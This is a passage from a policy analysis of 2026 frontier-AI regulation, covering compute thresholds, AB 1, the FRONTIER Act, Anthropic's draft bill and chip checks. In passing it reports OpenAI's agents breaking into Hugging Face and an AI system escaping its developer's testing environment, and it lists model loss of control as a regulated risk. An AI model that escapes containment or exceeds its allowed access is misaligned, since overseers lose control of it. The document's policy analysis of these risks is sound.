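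Supporters of AB 1 say that SB 53 has proved too weak. The law "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe", said Andrew Doris of Secure AI Project, which sponsors the bill, in a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. He expects opponents to argue that it favours the leading laboratories, but says it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions fall on them. His argument is convincing for the embedded evaluators but less so for the basic duties, which would apply to developers at a tenth of SB 53's compute threshold.

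### SB 53 and AB 1 on the five questions

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many companies? | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, with the heaviest duties only above $100 million a year in frontier research spending |
| What must they do? | Publish plans and reports, follow their own plans, report incidents | Also assess models before internal use and release, host evaluators and report within 24 hours |
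| Permission first? | No | No, but the state can suspend training, use or release |
| Who sees the information? | The public, with redactions, and state officials in confidence | Also the embedded evaluators |
| Who pays? | Mostly developers, for modest paperwork | Developers for much more staff time, and taxpayers for a larger regulator |

AB 1 would be stricter than SB 53 on every question, though it would not require licenses. In some respects it also goes further than SB 1047. Its compute threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's, and it would let the state order a shutdown, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry one out. But AB 1 applies to companies that train models, so it leaves out the customer checks that SB 1047 would have required of computing cluster operators.

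Newsom still calls his 2024 veto "the right decision at the time". Wiener called the governor's change of mind "a 'Welcome to the team' situation", according to the CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost. The bill cannot move forward until the legislature returns in January, when Newsom leaves office, so his successor will decide whether to sign it. Congress may act first. A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

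## Powerful 2026 models trained below the legal threshold

On December 4, three days before legislators introduced AB 1, Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, which casts doubt on the premise that new dangers appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

### What Anthropic disclosed

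McCandlish said in the statement reported by IT之家 that outsiders overestimate how much compute goes into Claude. He said some models used well under 10²⁶ FLOP, and much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

He gave no totals for individual models and no accounting method. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training stages. Other accounting choices, such as whether to count failed runs or the training of a larger model that supplied some of the data, could still put a model above or below the threshold. A model can also advance the frontier in one field, such as coding, without leading in the dangerous ones.

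Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the disclosure. It advertises Anthropic's efficiency, but it also gives competitors information that laboratories normally keep secret, and it supports the case for a lower threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

He also said that the 10²⁶ threshold had kept the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents outside regulation. The official summary of AB 1 is less definite on this point, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data.

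Anthropic made a smaller disclosure of this kind in 2025. It told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It also said that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the correction. Under the earlier assumptions, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Which models are probably on each side

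Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training run sizes on LessWrong, guessed in a reply to backslashN that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that Opus 5.0 possibly did too. He expects that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, took more, and that Opus 5.5 probably did as well.

To fit the disclosure, Nesov cut his estimate for the Opus 4 series by about three-quarters. The formula from the first section, C ≈ 6 × N × D, reproduces both of his figures:

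| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The revised guess can't confirm the disclosure, because Nesov chose it to match. His estimates also vary too much for a regulator to enforce a threshold with them. His earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what was probably Mythos 5, while in his reply he supposes 3 × 10²⁶ for the closely related Fable 5.0. Part of that gap may come from assuming 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic.

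A model of the revised size would still be expensive to train. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 25,000 H100s would need 84 days to perform 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $100 million. So the disclosure is much weaker evidence against the claim that only a few rich companies can train frontier models.

Other developers have continued to build much larger models. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the totals cover pre-training and fine-tuning and are not adjusted for numerical precision. More compute still makes models more capable, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP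 no longer separates frontier models from the rest.

### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by two-thirds each year, as assumed earlier, an ability that first requires 10²⁶ FLOP will require 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. The cost would fall from $140 million to about $5 million, even if chips get no cheaper.

Threefold is a round number near the lower end of published estimates. The best-known study compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that every 8.4 months developers needed only half as much compute to get the same performance, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4.5 months to 14.3, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

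Newer estimates based on benchmark scores are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and uses families of models built the same way to measure how much extra compute alone improves ability. It attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. Among the models with the best methods, the gain from those methods is about ninefold a year, with estimates ranging from threefold to fortyfold.

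The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. The post tracks the least compute that any model has used to match a known level of ability. One commenter on LessWrong considers 60-fold an overestimate but threefold too low for catch-up progress.

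One of the newest experiments, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), points the other way. They took a published model recipe and a public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

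| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | What 10²⁶ FLOP becomes after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han, small training runs | 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9-fold | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Nobody should take the last row literally. It would mean that a $140 million model cost about $650 to match three years later.

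Small experiments may understate the gain at the frontier, because many improvements work better in large runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), ten years of progress may amount to only a 20-fold gain in efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. This slightly strengthens the case for compute thresholds, since the developers with the most compute gain the most from these improvements.

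Most of the gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Patel and Han's results are consistent with this. This matters to regulators because a law that counts operations treats a trillion training tokens the same whether or not they were carefully chosen.

Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since February than in the previous four years. Developers can also lower loss by using more compute, so the sevenfold figure does not measure algorithmic progress alone. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for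 two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once and made its runs bigger. But a METR commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks compute efficiency is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains in training efficiency inside AI companies. He guesses that a company calculates the gain by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match its new model's performance, then dividing by the compute used to train the new model. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP and the new model used 3 × 10²⁵, the gain is about threefold. The companies could settle much of the disagreement by publishing these figures.

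The LessWrong discussion also covered international agreements. backslashN worries that Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public, depends on inspectors monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, unmonitored clusters might be enough to train them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it still takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

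### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers train models with reinforcement learning: a model attempts problems many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the skills this teaches include solving science problems and writing code.

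Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute within the same few months, and that progress accelerated at about that time on three of four measures. The timing makes it harder to separate the effects of the two changes. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

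A law can count the compute used in this stage, as SB 53 does, but the total depends on which operations the law includes. A model with N active parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length at each problem and trains on only the best, it uses about 20N operations on generation and 6N on training for every token it trains on. A count that left out generation would miss about 77% of the compute. Anthropic hasn't explained whether its figure includes discarded attempts.

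### Inference compute and distillation

The compute a finished model spends on reasoning does not add to its training compute, and it can vary widely between tasks. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, while a 10-million-token attempt takes ten thousand times as many.

Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training. He argues that this makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. An evaluator who stops after $100 of reasoning may miss something that a patient attacker would find for $10,000. Better methods also cut the price of inference. *Efficiency vs Capability* puts this reduction at 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models at a fixed score on a hard science test, with a 90%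 range of 1.5 to 6.8.

Distillation gets around a threshold in another way. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion:

1. The parent generates the text, which takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. The student trains on it, which takes 6 × (10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁴.
3. The total is 7 × 10²⁴, below both the American and the European thresholds, even if the parent took 3 × 10²⁶ to train.

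When a student model is trained on a parent model's outputs, the EU adds the parent's training compute to the student's. This works if one company owns both models, but a company that trains on a competitor's outputs may not know how much compute the parent used.

Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may be partly distilled from Mythos 5's base model. If he is right, the larger model came first, and a threshold could have alerted regulators to its new abilities when they first appeared but would have missed the smaller model that acquired them through distillation.

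### Critics who expected this

Sara Hooker made the best-known early criticism in 2024, when she led the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models were increasingly beating much larger ones. One of Cohere's own models outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4's release, with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters, according to Dean Ball's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional.

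Ball objected on economic grounds that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to cut their use of compute, which they all want to do already because of its cost. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies have to economise, and for the largest laboratories a tiny improvement in efficiency saves millions of dollars. US law also regulates banks more strictly as they grow, but that works tolerably well because banks want to grow anyway.

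Avoiding regulation is probably a weak reason so far to train below the threshold. SB 53's paperwork costs little next to a $140 million training run, so a developer is unlikely to redesign a model to avoid it. The incentive would grow if the duties above the threshold became heavier.

Ball thought that if legislators kept raising the threshold with the frontier, the law would cover only large companies that he believed already took safety seriously, while smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If legislators left the threshold at 10²⁶, they would eventually regulate much of the industry. The 2026 models suggest that a fixed threshold can also miss some of the frontier before it reaches the rest of the industry. Ball would still have allowed reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute. For safety, he preferred amendments to existing law, voluntary technical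 standards and better red-teaming practices.

In early 2025, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that years of ever-larger pre-training runs had made "relatively focused and light-touch" regulation possible, because officials could see who was building the most capable models and roughly predict what those models would be able to do. He feared that pre-training would soon reach a limit, perhaps because developers would run out of good text. Chips would then become easier to get, and more companies would catch up and compete through methods that are harder to track.

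Pre-training has not stalled as he feared, judging by GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's falling loss. But he was right that the link between training scale and ability would weaken. He offers regulators three options: require more transparency, find a new bottleneck to regulate, or build a more capable regulator. He sees dangers in each. For example, an artificial bottleneck could entrench the largest companies, and a government able to monitor AI closely could abuse that power. He suggests that developers who train on particularly sensitive data, such as biological data, could face extra duties regardless of compute, a rule narrow enough to stay light-touch.

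### What it would cost to repair the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. If it were 10²⁵ FLOP, a model of Nesov's revised size would exceed it sevenfold. But if training efficiency improved threefold a year, an equally capable model could be trained below the threshold in less than two years, and if it improved ninefold a year, in eleven months. A lower threshold would also burden more developers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about three times as many models will be above 10²⁵ FLOP as above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. Legislators can exempt smaller companies with a spending test, but they can't lower the threshold many more times, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which a great many businesses can afford.

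Lawmakers could instead count more of the compute. Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, so counting that would not bring the Claude models above 10²⁶. Adding a parent model's compute might do so, if Nesov is right about distillation. Developers would then have to record where their training text came from and ask suppliers for figures they may not have.

Counting inference is less practical, because the total depends on how many people use a model. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day with 100 billion active parameters performs 2 × 10²³ operations daily and would pass 10²⁶ in 500 days. The rule would cover a harmless but popular chatbot and miss a dangerous model with few users. A limit on compute per task would correspond more closely to danger, but someone would have to monitor how customers use the model.

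Testing for capability directly would address all four causes, and McCandlish wants policy to take models' abilities into account. It is also the most burdensome fix, because it requires testing every model, which the compute filter was meant to avoid. A less burdensome version would start with ordinary benchmarks, which most developers run anyway, and require specialised tests only for models that score near the frontier. But general benchmark scores are of little use in judging a model built for biology.

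Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that compute is only a first filter. This argument holds only if the filter rarely misses a dangerous model. The threshold California and New York use, 10²⁶ operations, now misses models that advanced the frontier, so the argument fails at that threshold.

A more modest light-touch case for compute governance still holds if the threshold is lower. Compute can still show that a university laboratory with $100,000 to spend has not trained a frontier model from scratch, and a government can safely leave most such developers alone. But compute can't reliably rank the models of companies that spend $100 million or more. For those companies, officials need the power to add models that perform like the ones already covered, similar to the European Commission's power of designation. Few companies would face new duties, but they could no longer tell from the number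 of training operations alone whether the rule covered them.

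## The 2026 federal bills and the dispute over who should be covered

Two federal proposals from 2026 would take over most of what California, New York and Illinois now require of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, which some leading models now fall below, but lets the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model by its own order. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ but require the department to go to court before suspending a model.

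### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues in July. According to Obernolte's office, one of the four, Erin Houchin, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The duties grow with the company's size, measured by its revenue and spending over the past three years, including those of affiliated companies.

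| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
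| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously |

In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. That fairly describes whom it covers, but its duties are much heavier than SB 53's. California lets a company decide what goes into its framework, while this bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a report that was 30 days late could cost $30 million.

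The bill also closes a gap in California's SB 53 by counting loss of control as an incident even if no one dies or is injured.

The strictest duty falls on the very large developers, and it works like this:

1. The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months it sends a report to the company and the Commerce Department, with any corrections it recommends.
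2. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

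The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test could be lenient. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million, so a model that brings its users billions of dollars in benefits would pass easily. An unfavorable opinion also carries no automatic penalty. The bill fines companies for refusing access or failing to respond, but it doesn't list falling short of the standard as a violation.

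Verifiers still have some reason to be strict. They need a federal licence and can lose it if a model they approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The licence matters because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

### How the Commerce Department could stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk of much the same kind of catastrophe as SB 53 describes, with the same minimum casualties and dollar damage.

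The department must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department has 30 days to decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

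Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge heard any other kind of challenge. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Orders extend to modified versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, to later models trained largely on its outputs. This deals with distillation better than a compute threshold can. But the original model must still have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the department couldn't use this power against a dangerous model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

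The bill tells the Under Secretary to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds every two years and take algorithmic efficiency into account, but it allows only increases. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, developers would need only a ninth as much compute for the same model by the next review, and only Congress could lower the compute threshold in response.

### What would happen to state law

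The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the rules.

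A June draft by the same two sponsors proposed overriding state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The override in the July bill has no end date.

The override would bar states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, whatever its training compute, but the federal duty that replaces the state rules begins at 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP escaped its developer's control, federal law would not require a report, and California could not require one even after passing AB 1. This gap may be a drafting mistake, but several of the leading 2026 models seem to fall within it.

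The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no later action as of early September. No AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

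### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws, but in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". The Decoder reported that he wanted outside testing in four areas of risk and a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. He compared this to how the US aviation regulator inspects aircraft.

Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this and described the draft as its June framework in legislative form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text with no sponsor or bill number, an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties.

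The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including later training, and has a second tier with a $500 million revenue threshold, the same as SB 53's. The biggest laboratories would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and their payment couldn't depend on the result.

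To block a model's release or use, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act has the same damage and casualty thresholds but lists more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

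The larger difference is that a federal court in Washington would decide whether to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

### The backlash and the promised revision

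Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim (2026) collects their main objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who was "viscerally angry", points out that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

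Calvin also argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a model than it is today. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would bar state legislatures and courts, as well as any other agency or official, from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act similarly makes its own procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't stop states from suspending models, so California could probably keep the emergency powers proposed in AB 1.

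The draft would also never allow the department to set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Because the draft would override state law as well, only Congress could strengthen the rules. That is a serious weakness in a bill from a company that expects AI to advance very quickly.

Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates its own research. He thinks the draft puts obstacles in the way of blocking a model because of how a "capricious executive branch" treated Anthropic. It is reasonable to want a judge involved, since an official who can switch off one company's product for 45 days can also use that power as a threat. But a court that starts from scratch may be too slow when a risk is already imminent. Congress could let an order take effect at once and send it to a judge within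 a week, but neither text does this.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. The promised revision is narrower than critics wanted because it would not change the self-certification or the need to go to court.

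On December 7 Amodei said the text fell short of a formal bill and admitted he hadn't read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document. He also said the company's position on regulation hadn't changed.

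### The two proposals on the five questions

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many companies? | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those that also spent $1 billion in three years | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a second tier based on $500 million in revenue |
| What must they do? | Publish reports and report incidents; larger ones meet federal minimum requirements and hire auditors | Publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo evaluations every 180 days |
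| Permission first? | No, but large developers must register, and the Commerce Department can suspend a model | No, and only a court can suspend a model |
| Who sees the information? | The department, attorneys general and licensed verifiers; the public gets redacted reports | The evaluators and the department; the public gets the safety plans |
| Who pays? | Developers, for audits and fees, and taxpayers, for a new office | Mostly developers, for their evaluators |

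Which proposal is lighter depends on the company. A start-up with a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act but some under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic would probably have lighter duties under its own draft. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, so it would almost certainly meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test for a very large developer. Its largest models also probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

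### Is 10²⁵ FLOP too low?

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, criticized the draft's threshold the day after Politico's story. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes.

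His comparison is accurate for the largest models. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 94 times the proposed threshold. The comparison is misleading for others, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶. Anthropic therefore replies to Sacks that a higher threshold misses powerful models, and that it expects the lower one to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

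There is some reason to doubt the second half of that answer. Anthropic would have more models under the rules, but it already writes safety reports about them and has the staff to write more. Writing such reports could be a bigger problem for a company training its first large model, and Sacks is right that fixed costs favour rich companies.

The number of smaller companies at risk of being covered depends partly on the price of a 10²⁵ run, which is about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $24 million at the highest H100 rate quoted earlier. A start-up that has raised $50 million could pay for one. But Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final run, in data, experiments and failed attempts. On that estimate, developing a model at the threshold could cost up to $140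 million at the $2 rate. Appenzeller and Perault write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and opposes compute thresholds, so they have no reason to overstate the cost.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is a big exaggeration today, because few start-ups spend that much and most build products on models that others trained. The 77 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast for this year come from all over the world, many of them from large companies.

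But Sacks did write "eventually", and if chips keep improving at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a $14 million run will cost about $2.7 million in five years. As an example of a fixed threshold becoming outdated, Appenzeller and Perault cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group PauseAI to require government approval for models with more than a billion parameters. Two years later, most commercial models were above that size.

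How a law treats fine-tuning could matter more than where it sets the threshold. A company can adapt an open model with 10²² FLOP, which costs about $14,000. SB 53 exempts such a company, but a federal law that did not make clear whether such companies are covered could include thousands of small businesses at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a fair number even at 10²⁶.

### Choosing companies instead of models

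Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulation apply to companies rather than individual models. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, the rules cover a developer if it meets a company-level test, such as a threshold for yearly spending on AI research and development. The developer's duties can then extend to everything it does, including its security and its internal use of unfinished models.

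After the events of 2026, a threshold based on spending has a big advantage over one based on compute. A lab that learns to train a leading model with less compute can fall below a compute threshold, but it still pays thousands of researchers and rents huge numbers of chips for experiments. Anthropic would exceed a spending threshold of $1 billion a year many times over, even if its training became much more efficient.

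Appenzeller and Perault object that costs are hard to assign to a model when several companies have contributed to it. They cite a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Meta model on examples from DeepSeek's own larger model. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but the research and development behind all the models involved probably cost closer to $1 billion. This is a strong argument against a test based on one model's cost, but a much weaker one against a test based on company-wide spending, which each company can take from its own accounts. Regulators would still have to define AI spending, and a company could try to record research spending under another category.

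Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. They warn that a low threshold would still catch start-ups, and cite a Colorado proposal that set its exemption at $5 million. They prefer a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came near that figure in 2025, so a rule at that level would have missed two of the companies that frontier laws are mainly meant to cover.

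Three invented companies show how the triggers differ:

- A rich start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $1.2 billion on AI in the past year, but has sold nothing.
- A retailer with $120 billion in yearly sales has trained a small model with 10²³ FLOP, for about $140,000.
- An open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its models' parameters, has trained one with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It spends $150 million a year on frontier research and has $40 million in revenue.

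| Trigger | Rich start-up | Retailer | Open-weight developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's draft, $500 million revenue tier | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AB 1, large developers | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Spending over $1 billion a year | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
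| Revenue over $100 billion | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

Revenue is the worst test when used alone, because it covers the retailer and misses both companies with powerful models. Adding a revenue condition to other tests also weakens a rule. For example, the rich start-up meets the FRONTIER Act's compute and spending tests but avoids the framework, audit and registration requirements because it has no sales. It would still have to publish a report with each new model and report incidents, and the Commerce Department could suspend its model. Removing the $50 million revenue condition would bring in few companies, because hardly anyone can spend $1 billion on AI without being a serious developer.

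Open-weight developers are the hardest case. Revenue is a poor measure of their influence because they give their main product away. Some social media users have asked whether Anthropic's approach would put these competitors at a disadvantage. At 10²⁵ FLOP it might, since they would have to pay for compliance without selling access to the model. But there is also a safety reason to look at them early. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders bind only the developer and anyone working with it, so they wouldn't apply to other people who had already downloaded the weights. The bill requires a report on a new model only by the time of release, when it may be too late to stop the model from spreading.

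Spending and compute thresholds miss different companies, so legislators could apply the duties to any company that exceeds either one. A rule covering anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or spends $1 billion a year on AI development would include the rich start-up and Anthropic and exempt the retailer, but it would miss the open-weight developer. Legislators would have to lower one of the two figures to cover that developer too. They could then require only a short report from it before release, which is a small burden for a company that spends $150 million a year.

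## Checks on chips: where they are and what they computed

The federal and state rules described so far rely on each developer to calculate its own compute total. Chips could provide independent evidence. Advanced AI chips already carry cryptographic keys that identify them, and researchers have designed ways to check where a chip is and, more ambitiously, what it has computed.

Supporters say such checks could replace blunter controls. A government that can tell whether a chip has stayed in Malaysia has less reason to limit how many chips Malaysia may buy. If it can also tell what a cluster was used to train, it has less reason to deny chips to the cluster's owner. Location checks are close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States, while checks on computation are still mostly at the research stage.

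### How a timed signal limits where a chip can be

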